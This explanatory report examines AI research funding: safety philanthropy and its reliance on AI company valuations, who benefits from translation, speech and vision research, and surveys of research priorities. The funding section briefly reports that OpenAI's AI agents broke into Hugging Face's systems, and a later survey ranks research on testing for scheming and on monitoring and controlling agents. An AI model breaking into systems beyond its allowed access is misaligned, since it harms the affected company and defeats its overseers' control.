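Funders also dispute the suggestion that they have something to gain. Coefficient and Moskovitz's foundation by default give away any equity from their investments in AI and biosecurity companies, to avoid a financial interest in the policies they fund. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes the arrangement from the recipient's side. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says none of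 its donors dominates. These are reasonable answers to a charge of self-interest, but one organisation still decides which safety research gets most of the philanthropic money.

### Money that depends on share prices

Much of the money expected after 2026 depends on AI companies staying valuable. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. At that valuation, the company's 5% alone is worth $75 billion, about 40 times all the safety philanthropy expected in 2026. Only some of it is likely to go to AI safety, and the amount recipients can spend will depend on the share price when the shares are sold.

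Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes. He said this depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Chen, asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance at 10% or somewhat more. A fall of that size would cut the $75 billion to $15 billion. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their money tied to AI, so a crash could shrink the wealth of old and new safety funders together. According to another comment, this might matter less than it seems, because safety money would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

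The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and had given AI safety projects about $32 million by August. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and recipients of some later grants had to return the money.

Apart from the danger of a crash, Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, for example, one of the organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If future donors hold shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, a damaging investigation could reduce the wealth that funds later ones. The policy writer Anton Leicht wants safety groups to diversify their funding and their approach before the new money arrives, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

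### Whether the field can use more money

Grantmakers have long said that money is not their only constraint. Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that the organization had too few grantmakers, partly because qualified people were hard to hire, and that this had limited its giving. But when Favaloro's team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

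These two shortages call for different remedies. More staff can evaluate more proposals, but they cannot fund organisations that nobody has founded. Grantmakers have therefore started to commission work themselves. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which a funder writes a plan for a new organisation and then looks for someone to run it. Coefficient Giving has tried this on a large scale since September 2026 with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Funding ranges from $200,000 for a new organisation to more than $200 million for one ready to expand.

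Small projects, by contrast, are short of money. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a project run by Manifund, offered $1 million and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 91 would have cost about $2.8 million. The field could clearly absorb that much, but this is little evidence that it could absorb another billion.

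SFF recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than double the top of its $14 million to $28 million forecast. The chief executive of the company that runs the round admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators recommended never went forward.

Staffing may be the biggest limit on grantmaking at the OpenAI Foundation, the newest large funder. By November 2026, it had publicly named three people on its AI resilience team. If it gives the expected $250 million, each of them will have to grant more than $80 million in a year, compared with about $13 million for each of the 75 people Manifund estimates work on AI safety at Coefficient.

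## Who benefits from speech, vision and translation research

Vision and language are two of the largest topics in AI papers, and many people rely on translation software, speech recognisers and programs that read medical scans. A ratio of capability spending to safety spending counts this research as capability work and leaves out society's stake in it. Researchers have measured who benefits from some translation, speech and vision tools and who doesn't.

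### Better translation on eBay

In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own system for buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The software translated a buyer's search into English, then showed the titles of matching American listings in Spanish. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu used the switch as a natural experiment in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2018).

eBay's new system for translating searches was a modest improvement on Bing's. eBay had three linguists judge translations of its 500 most frequent searches, and a majority accepted 91.4% of the new system's translations and 84.4% of Bing's. For example, the new system translated "ropa femenina" as "women's clothing", while Bing gave "clothes female".

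To isolate the effect on trade, the economists compared the change in American exports to the affected countries with the change in exports to other countries:

log(exports to country *c* in month *t*) = *β* × (treated × after) + exchange rate + country effect + month effect + error

The term in brackets is 1 for the Spanish-speaking countries after the switch and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the estimated effect. If exports grew 25% in those countries and 5% elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect of the translator would be roughly 20 percentage points. This works only if exports to both groups would otherwise have grown at the same pace, as they had in the year before the switch. Extra sales to Mexico might have displaced sales to other countries, so the economists also compared eBay exports with American exports outside eBay to the same Latin American countries.

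From the six months before the switch to the six months after, the quantity of goods exported rose by 17.5% and their value by 13.1%. Measured against exports outside eBay, the rise in value was 11.8%. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu later published a version in *Management Science* with a headline effect of 10.9%, which is more than a third lower than in the working paper and is the better figure to quote.

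Prices fell slightly, so buyers gained more than sellers. Exports grew most for cheap items, for listings with long titles and among inexperienced buyers, as one would expect if poor translation had been the obstacle.

The study measures an upgrade to translation between two languages with hundreds of millions of speakers, on one website. It counts American exports, so it can't show whether shops in Latin America lost customers. eBay supplied the data, and at least one of the economists disclosed a financial relationship that might be relevant. According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, Brynjolfsson also warned against generalising, because eBay had to change almost nothing else to benefit from the new software, while most uses of machine learning require a company to reorganise its work first.

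Still, this is unusually good evidence that plain capability research, paid for by a company for its own profit, helped ordinary customers.

### Speech recognition for disabled people

Dysarthria is a group of disorders that weaken or slur speech, often after a stroke or because of Parkinson's disease. Researchers usually measure how well software copes with it by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

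In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), the word error rate often exceeds 30% for people with moderate dysarthria. For those with severe dysarthria, it often exceeds 60%, which makes a transcript close to useless.

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that showed how far researchers could reduce such errors with suitable data. The organizers gave teams more than 300 hours of recordings for training and development, then tested their systems on people who were not in those recordings. The full collection covered 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The best unmodified public model, a version of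 OpenAI's Whisper, had an error rate of 17.82%, compared with 8.11% for the winning team's system.

All the leading entries adapted large general-purpose recognisers made by OpenAI or NVIDIA to disabled speakers, so the gain depended on earlier capability research that had nothing to do with disability. It also depended on someone collecting recordings of disabled speakers. From 2008 to 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for such tests had only 16 speakers. Over those years the lowest error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for dysarthric speech and to a fifth for other speech, so disabled speakers benefited from the general progress but fell further behind everyone else in relative terms.

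Newer models don't automatically help either. Without adaptation, Whisper large-v3 made errors on 22.81% of the words in the competition's final test, five percentage points more than large-v2.

About three-quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, so the 8.11% is weak evidence about rarer conditions. Word errors are also an imperfect guide to usefulness. When a speaker asked "how do you spell exercise", one system produced "how do you feel exercise", an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which kept almost all of the meaning but had an error rate of 40%. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) likewise cautions that word errors alone can't establish whether a recogniser helps a disabled person.

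There is much less evidence from daily life. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes one patient with severe dysarthria who had also lost most of the ability to produce and understand language. A recogniser trained on the patient's voice, with a small vocabulary of useful words, made communication more reliable. This is encouraging, but one case can't show how many people would benefit.

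### Speakers whom the recognisers serve badly

Accents produce a similar gap. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between standard southern British and Irish English, to 26, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English.

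The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. For particular accents, some new systems had error rates up to 65 points higher than their predecessors.

Metzger and colleagues chose to study the worst-served accent, so a typical minority accent would have a smaller gap. Sixteen systems are also too few to rule out a slow improvement. But if larger models were closing the gap quickly, the improvement would probably have shown up in more than two sets.

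Speech recognition for African American English has a similar history. Researchers documented racial disparities in commercial recognisers in 2020, and studies in 2024 still found uneven performance, according to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026). It is still unclear whether more data will fix this or whether particular features of pronunciation and grammar cause the problem.

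The gaps probably last partly because developers seldom test for them. Metzger and colleagues found 61 evaluations on English test sets in the technical reports for these systems, and only 12 considered accent diversity at all. A developer who never tests Vietnamese-accented English won't notice when a new model gets worse at it. Early funding also shaped the test sets. The US Defense Department paid for several influential collections of recordings, which researchers described mainly by their size in hours and words, not by who was speaking.

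### Medical scans

Vision research has produced some of the best evidence of benefit, because medicine has a tradition of randomised trials. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report on the Swedish MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas.

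| Outcome, published January 2026 | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the trial's main outcome, the rate of cancers that appear between screenings, chosen because these cancers tend to be aggressive. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore established that AI screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance, but not that it reduced these cancers. AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which matters where radiologists are scarce.

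In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez listed the trial's limits. It took place in one country, involved one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and did not assess whether the software was worth its cost. It also collected no data on race or ethnicity, so it would not have shown whether the software works less well for some groups of women, as speech recognisers do for some groups of speakers.

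Two smaller trials tested AI on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if not caught early. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports on a racially and ethnically diverse group of patients aged 8 to 21 at an American diabetes clinic. All 81 patients offered an AI eye exam during their visit had one. Of the 83 who were instead referred to an eye specialist and given advice, only 22% had an exam within six months.

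In Rwanda, some patients whose scans showed signs of disease got their results immediately from software, while others waited for a person to grade the images. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for this disease, reports that 51.5% of the first group went to their specialist appointment, compared with 39.6% of the second. With only 275 patients, the difference was barely statistically significant.

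Much of the benefit in both trials came from speed and convenience. A human grader in the clinic might have done as well, but few clinics can afford one. The trials therefore support using AI where specialists are scarce, even if the software reads scans no better than a specialist.

### Surveillance patents

Computer vision research also supports surveillance. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues traced papers from CVPR, a leading vision conference, to the patents that cite them. They covered more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents, according to the publisher's summary, *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (Nature Asia, 2025).

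The team coded a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by the kind of data each was designed to extract. Faces and other body parts, people going about activities such as shopping, and the places where people live and work all counted as data about people. 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted such data. Across the full collection, the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most such papers.

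Abeba Birhane, one of the study's leaders, told Trinity College Dublin that the team had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to the usual view that only a small minority of vision papers are harmful. Part of the evidence was that papers often call people "objects", which makes it harder for a reader to see what the technology could be used for.

An earlier count gives a very different impression. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, estimated that 5.5% of about 260,000 vision papers from 2015 to 2019 dealt with surveillance. They counted six tasks:

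- recognising faces
- recognising the same person in different footage
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool face recognition

The two studies differ mostly in what they count. A program that helps a driverless car avoid pedestrians extracts data about people, so it would fall within the 90%, but it performs none of the six tasks. Acharya and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they left out general techniques such as cleaning up blurry images, which can improve both wedding photos and security footage. Such general-purpose tasks appeared in about half of the vision papers from 2019.

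Neither percentage measures harm. The 90% figure covers vision research that could serve surveillance, whether or not it does. 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, an article on an earlier preprint of the study, says the "vast majority" of vision research leads to surveillance technology, which the figure can't support. The link to patents is more direct evidence, though companies leave many of their patents unused. The fivefold rise is in number rather than share, and vision research as a whole grew enormously over the same decades.

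In a commentary published alongside the study, Jathan Sadowski agreed that it revealed close ties between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies. The closest thing to a rebuttal, *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology* (Castro, 2023), predates the study and responds to Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal. Castro argues that privacy advocates define "surveillance technology" far too broadly. His criticism is somewhat persuasive when applied to a category that includes pictures of homes and offices, but much less so for patents for identifying people in a crowd.

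### Which languages get the research

Language research has a gap of its own. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, measured how well technologies such as translation, question answering and speech synthesis serve the world's roughly 6,500 languages. They gave each language a utility score *u*, which is the quality of the technology in that language divided by the best attainable quality. They then weighted each score by the language's share of demand, *d*, and added up the results:

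*M* = sum over languages of *d* × *u*

If everyone had perfect technology, *M* would be 1. Demand can mean different things, so Blasi and colleagues calculated it from the number of speakers, *n*, with an adjustable exponent:

*d* = *n*^τ / (sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

Translation from English scored 0.25 when every speaker counted equally (τ = 1), but about 0.005 when every language counted equally regardless of how many people speak it (τ = 0). The second score was much lower because published results covered only 101 languages.

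They also estimated each language's economic weight. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers make up about 1.3% of Mexico's population, for example, so they assigned Nahuatl 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. The GDP assigned to a language predicted the number of research papers about it considerably better than its number of speakers did. Researchers may favor languages with more money behind them, but rich countries also have more universities, whose staff may study the languages they speak.

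Comparing Bengali with German shows how much the choice of weight matters. Blasi and colleagues gave Bengali a translation utility of 0.148 and German one of 0.356. Their population figures, which seem to leave out people who also speak English, are 232.8 million for Bengali and 30.4 million for German. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy associated with German is eight times as large as that associated with Bengali, and that a funder can raise the utility of either language, but not both, by 0.1.

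| Weight | Bengali's share | German's share | Combined score *M* | Gain from improving Bengali | Gain from improving German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 88% | 12% | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0.012 |
| Economy | 11% | 89% | 0.333 | 0.011 | 0.089 |

The same translation systems score poorly when languages are weighted by number of speakers and almost twice as well when they are weighted by economic size. The funder should choose Bengali under the first weighting and German under the second. Actual research matched the economic weighting much more closely. Blasi and colleagues found 58 studies of translation between German and English, and two between Bengali and English.

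A company that earns its money from customers has good reason to use something like the economic weight, but a public funder may not. This gives some support to Slavkovik's argument that public money should pay for models in each language. Academic incentives don't correct the imbalance either, since papers that cover more languages don't attract more citations.

Volunteer networks of linguists have closed some of the gap at little cost. They have built datasets for analysing word forms in more than 140 languages, and their members earned publications for it. Volunteers can do less for translation and speech synthesis, which need far more data and computing.

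These scores date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and are a poor guide to how well today's models translate Bengali. More recent work on speech suggests that a model can cover a language without serving everyone who speaks it. Meta built its 2023 speech recogniser, MMS, to cover more languages, and followed it with Omnilingual in November 2025. Metzger and colleagues found that each model's technical report used five English test sets, none chosen for its variety of accents. Fleurs, a widely used multilingual test set, appears to represent English with only mainstream American speech.

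Companies also dominate this work. They developed eight of the ten families of recognisers that Metzger and colleagues examined. Mozilla, which a nonprofit foundation owns, and Carnegie Mellon University developed the other two. Public money has a clearer role in measuring the gaps. An NSF grant supported Blasi and colleagues' study.

### What a grant label leaves out

The field named on a grant is weak evidence of who will benefit from the research. A database might list under "speech recognition" both a grant to recognise the speech of people with Parkinson's and a grant to cut the error rate on American audiobooks by another tenth of a percentage point. A new method of detecting objects could be used in a car, a clinic or a police camera, and the researcher who applied for the grant may not have known which. An uneven split of funding between fields therefore can't by itself prove that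 society is getting too little.

These benefits do not prove that research funding is divided correctly. Companies would probably have paid for better English speech recognisers anyway, because they can sell them, so extra public money there may have achieved little. Recordings of disabled speakers had no such market, and the best public collection stayed tiny for 15 years. Paying for more of those recordings fixed the shortage, which moving money out of speech research altogether would not have done.

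## Where researchers and the public say work is needed

Several groups have tried to list what society needs from AI research, not just single gaps such as the missing recordings of disabled speakers. Some compare their lists with published papers, while others ask experts or the public what should come first.

### Social problems and language research

*How Good Is NLP?* (Jin, Chauhan and colleagues, 2021) compared a list of pressing social problems with what researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were working on. One researcher went through the 570 long papers from the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference in the field, and judged that 89 (16%) had a clear social benefit. Most of those dealt with interpretability, misinformation or healthcare. Jin and colleagues found too few papers on education and a lack of attention to hunger,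 extreme poverty, clean water and clean energy.

In principle, they would have researchers choose a topic by its marginal impact:

marginal impact = *I*(progress + Δ) − *I*(progress)

Here *I* is the social benefit of a technology at a given stage of progress, and Δ is how far one more unit of a researcher's time or money would advance it. A crowded topic scores low even if it is important, because another researcher adds little. The chance of success matters too. But Jin and colleagues say nobody can yet calculate these quantities for language research, and their priority list doesn't use them.

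The list covers poverty, hunger, health, education, equality, clean water and clean energy, which are very nearly the first seven of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, in the UN's order. Jin and colleagues call education the fourth most important area, but it is simply the UN's Goal 4, and the UN did not number its goals by importance.

Much of the finding depends on this choice. Peace and strong institutions, the goal closest to misinformation, is number 16 and isn't on the list, so papers on misinformation look like misplaced effort. Accounting for the chance of success could also reverse the ranking. If hunger is three times as important as misinformation, but a language researcher is ten times as likely to make headway against misinformation, work on misinformation has the higher expected benefit, by 10 to 3. For clean water, the only project Jin and colleagues suggest is raising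 public awareness of sanitation, which suggests that language software can do little about some of the goals.

The annotator's categories may also have hidden some work. They included education, healthcare and legal applications, but a paper on food aid would have gone under "others".

*Beyond Good Intentions* (Gonzalez, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a later and larger study by some of the same researchers, used a better measure of importance. In a random sample of 5,000 papers from the ACL's archive, two annotators found 592 that served at least one UN goal.

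| UN goal | Papers (some serve more than one goal) |
|---|---|
| Health | 202 |
| Peace and institutions | 189 |
| Education | 96 |
| Innovation | 82 |
| Reduced inequalities | 31 |
| Gender equality | 18 |
| Partnership | 16 |
| Economy and work | 14 |
| Sustainable cities | 5 |
| Climate | 1 |
| Responsible consumption | 1 |
| Poverty, hunger, water, energy, life on land, life below water | 0 |

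Gonzalez and colleagues compared the distribution of papers across the whole archive with importance scores from a survey of 360 sustainability researchers. They found a strong mismatch, with poverty and climate among the neglected goals. The scores improve on the UN's numbering, but they measure how much each goal matters without accounting for how much language software could contribute to it. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the mismatch, including missing datasets and better funding for health research.

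Both studies looked only at ACL papers, which are a small part of the work. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined 309,208 papers, about four-fifths of them from journals and conferences with no link to the ACL. Of the social-good papers in those venues, 46.5% concerned health and 25.1% education, so education looks much less neglected than it did at ACL 2020. Even established ACL researchers were about three times as likely to address a social problem when they published elsewhere.

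LeFevre and colleagues used a very broad criterion, including any paper that a database had tagged as machine learning. One of their two example papers is about AI for radiology and dermatology. Their software for identifying social-good papers agreed with human judges 77.5% of the time. The percentages are uncertain, but the main result is hard to explain away. Counting only a field's own conferences misses most of its useful applications.

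Different lists of needs will produce different gaps. None of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, adopted in 2015, concerns harm from AI. *NLP for Social Good* (2025), a survey of the field, draws on both the goals and a 2025 report on global risks, including those from technology itself.

### Ten hard problems

The AI2050 programme began with AI rather than with existing social problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million to it over five years. The programme asks people to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and then to name the problems that someone must have solved along the way. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, review the ten answers:

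1. overcoming the scientific and technical limits of current AI
2. assuring the performance of AI systems and their training
3. aligning the systems' goals with human goals
4. enabling great applications
5. addressing economic disruption
6. ensuring that everyone can take part
7. deploying AI responsibly
8. addressing geopolitical disruption
9. governing the technology well
10. managing the philosophical upheaval of living with AI

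The first of the ten problems is capability research, the next two are mostly safety research, and the fourth includes AI for social good. The other six mainly need social-impact and governance research. The list shows that people who start from what benefits society can still count capability research as a need. It doesn't show that social-impact and governance research should get 60% of the money, because the problems aren't weighted and the first might cost more to solve than all the rest.

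Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, after interviewing two dozen experts. They would like to see AI tools that take over teachers' grading and record-keeping, or that help nurses treat patients where doctors are scarce. Their group, which includes employees of large technology companies, expects commercial interest to steer the technology unless people who work on AI deliberately aim for the common good.

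### Whether safety should get more priority

Many AI researchers have wanted more safety research for years. In 2016, 47% of those surveyed wanted it to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a figure of 68%, but noted that the two surveys defined safety differently. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked researchers again in 2023. Of the 1,329 who answered, 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

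AI Impacts defined AI safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. Respondents could have had anything from algorithmic bias to human extinction in mind.

The 70% figure also dates from 2023. Safety's share of papers at the three leading machine learning conferences has since grown more than fivefold, so someone who wanted more safety research then might be content today. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next round of the survey, from 2024, and sums up respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That round also came before most of the growth in safety papers.

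Respondents could ask for more without giving anything up, because the question didn't say what society should cut to pay for it. A survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came closer to a real choice by asking them to weigh two aims. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. The result doesn't show how much capability research those members would give up.

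O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own, larger survey in the summer of 2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. In one question, they asked respondents what single thing about AI worried them most.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
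| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the 3% figure as a corrective to media hype and notes that existential risk missed the top ten. But answers were so scattered that the tenth-ranked concern received only 4.0%, and the same reasoning would imply that researchers are hardly concerned about bias either. The answers are good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but poor evidence of how many take it seriously. Someone could easily worry most about fraud and still see a sizeable risk of extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

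O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and for asking them to estimate the probability of extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. This dispute matters less for the survey's question about priorities, which didn't ask for a forecast.

Low response is a problem for both camps. O'Donovan and colleagues could use replies from only about 4% of the people they emailed, and 77% of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations. People who answered a survey on AI's risks and benefits may care more about the subject than those who didn't, and nobody knows in which direction that would bias the results.

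### Which safety research experts would fund

Funders need to know which projects to support as well as whether to spend more. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas for *Expert Survey*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

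Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages:

promise = importance × tractability

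The maximum is 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
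| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 74 | Theory of why oversized networks work ("double descent") | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Theory of which solutions training methods favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of the training process | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, so the order at the top could easily change. All three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and its rank to sixth. One respondent also worried that this research would help developers make models more capable, which could cancel out the gain in safety.

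The broad pattern is more believable than the exact ranking of areas. Respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory, and they agreed most closely about the practical areas. They rated some security work as important but hard to make progress on. Controlling access to models, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, so $10 million probably wouldn't achieve much there.

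Published research follows a different pattern from the survey's rankings. The three machine learning conferences published far more papers on interpretability than on monitoring or on the control of untrustworthy models. In the survey, monitoring agents came 4th and control came 15th. Analysing a network's features and circuits, a central part of interpretability, came 60th, though checking and applying interpretability methods came 13th. Every area of research on how AI systems interact ranked in the top 30, but the three leading companies had published nothing on multi-agent safety by mid-2024. This comparison is tentative because the survey had so few raters.

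Experts may favour their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in these areas, and 52 of the 53 experts found at least one area both important and tractable. But favouritism can't explain all the ratings, because the experts who chose learning theory as an area of expertise gave it some of the lowest scores.

The ranking does not cover most social-impact research. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance, and every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability received too few ratings to be ranked. Of the respondents who described their background, 84% were in machine learning or computer science. The threshold for severe harm would also have disadvantaged research on problems such as biased hiring software, which can treat thousands of people unfairly without causing any deaths.

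Taken at face value, funding the survey's priorities wouldn't require enormous sums. Giving $10 million to each of the top 15 areas would cost $150 million over two years, roughly a quarter of what safety philanthropists gave in 2025 alone. Funders have probably provided some of that money already. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy was planning to spend $40 million on 21 research areas, including tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

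### What the public wants

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, argues in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that AI innovation doesn't serve the public's priorities. He lists those priorities as health, education, security and social care, and says the current focus is on creative content and commercial applications. He explains the mismatch by a cycle in which companies invest in R&D, the results raise productivity, and the surplus pays for more R&D. Lawrence thinks this cycle fails health, education and social care, presumably because better care for a frail person seldom produces a surplus to reinvest.

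Lawrence set this out in slides for a conference talk, which cite no poll or public dialogue for the four priorities. The argument is weaker for health than for some of the others, because medicine already gets a large share of AI papers and of US federal money for AI research. Lawrence may still be right about what reaches patients. Two of the failures in the slides are British public computer systems: the Post Office's Horizon, which led to wrongful prosecutions, and the health service's Lorenzo, which the government cancelled at a cost of more than £10 billion. Lawrence blames a gap between the technology and the people it was meant to serve, so more AI research would not have prevented either failure.

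British official statistics give firmer evidence, though they cover what people worry about rather than what they want. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, the public's three most common concerns about AI were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave AI researchers the same list, the researchers picked the same three. The two groups differed much more over benefits, with 36% of the public and less than 1% of researchers saying they didn't think AI could improve people's lives. A government that let researchers define "societal need" might therefore fund work on the harms that worry the public but overestimate how much people want new applications.

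Survey results depend on both the wording of the question and who is asked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. The students may have known more about the technology, had different politics, or answered when there was less public alarm about AI.

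None of these polls included a question about research funding. Someone can agree that preventing extinction from AI is a global priority without wanting to fund interpretability, and someone who fears cybercrime may want more police rather than more research. Pollsters could learn more by telling people roughly how much each kind of research receives now, then asking them to divide a fixed budget among medical tools, better translation, safety tests and studies of AI's effect on jobs.

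### Present harms or catastrophic risks

People who want less emphasis on capability research disagree about whether the money should go first to reducing the harms AI already causes or to preventing catastrophes.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue, with the first camp, that researchers and policymakers should work on problems that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. These problems can be studied now, and they harm some people more than others, so neglecting them leaves those people to bear the harm. They also distrust confident predictions of disaster, because sociologists have found that people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed, and because some of the most outspoken people on AI have money or influence at stake. Finally, they think talk of extremes may alienate the public and discourage people from taking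 part in decisions about AI.

The case for working on catastrophic risk starts from the scale of the possible harm. Jin and colleagues observe that preventing extinction has an almost infinite value, so even a tiny chance of success would justify considerable effort. Taken literally, this reasoning would put extinction at the top of their own priority list, but the list doesn't include it. It would also rank any project with a remote chance of preventing extinction above every project without one. To be usable, the argument needs a finite value for preventing extinction and an estimate of how much the next grant would reduce the risk. Economic models try to supply both.

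Advocates also appeal to expert opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put it at 10% to 25%. Amodei runs an AI company, so the first camp can question his estimate, though it's not obvious that a financial interest would lead him to call the technology dangerous. The objection is weaker against Bengio, who is a university professor.

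But people who think the risk is high don't necessarily want a larger research budget. The proposed agreement would halt the race to build superintelligence, and someone who expects safety research to fail might well prefer that over more grants.

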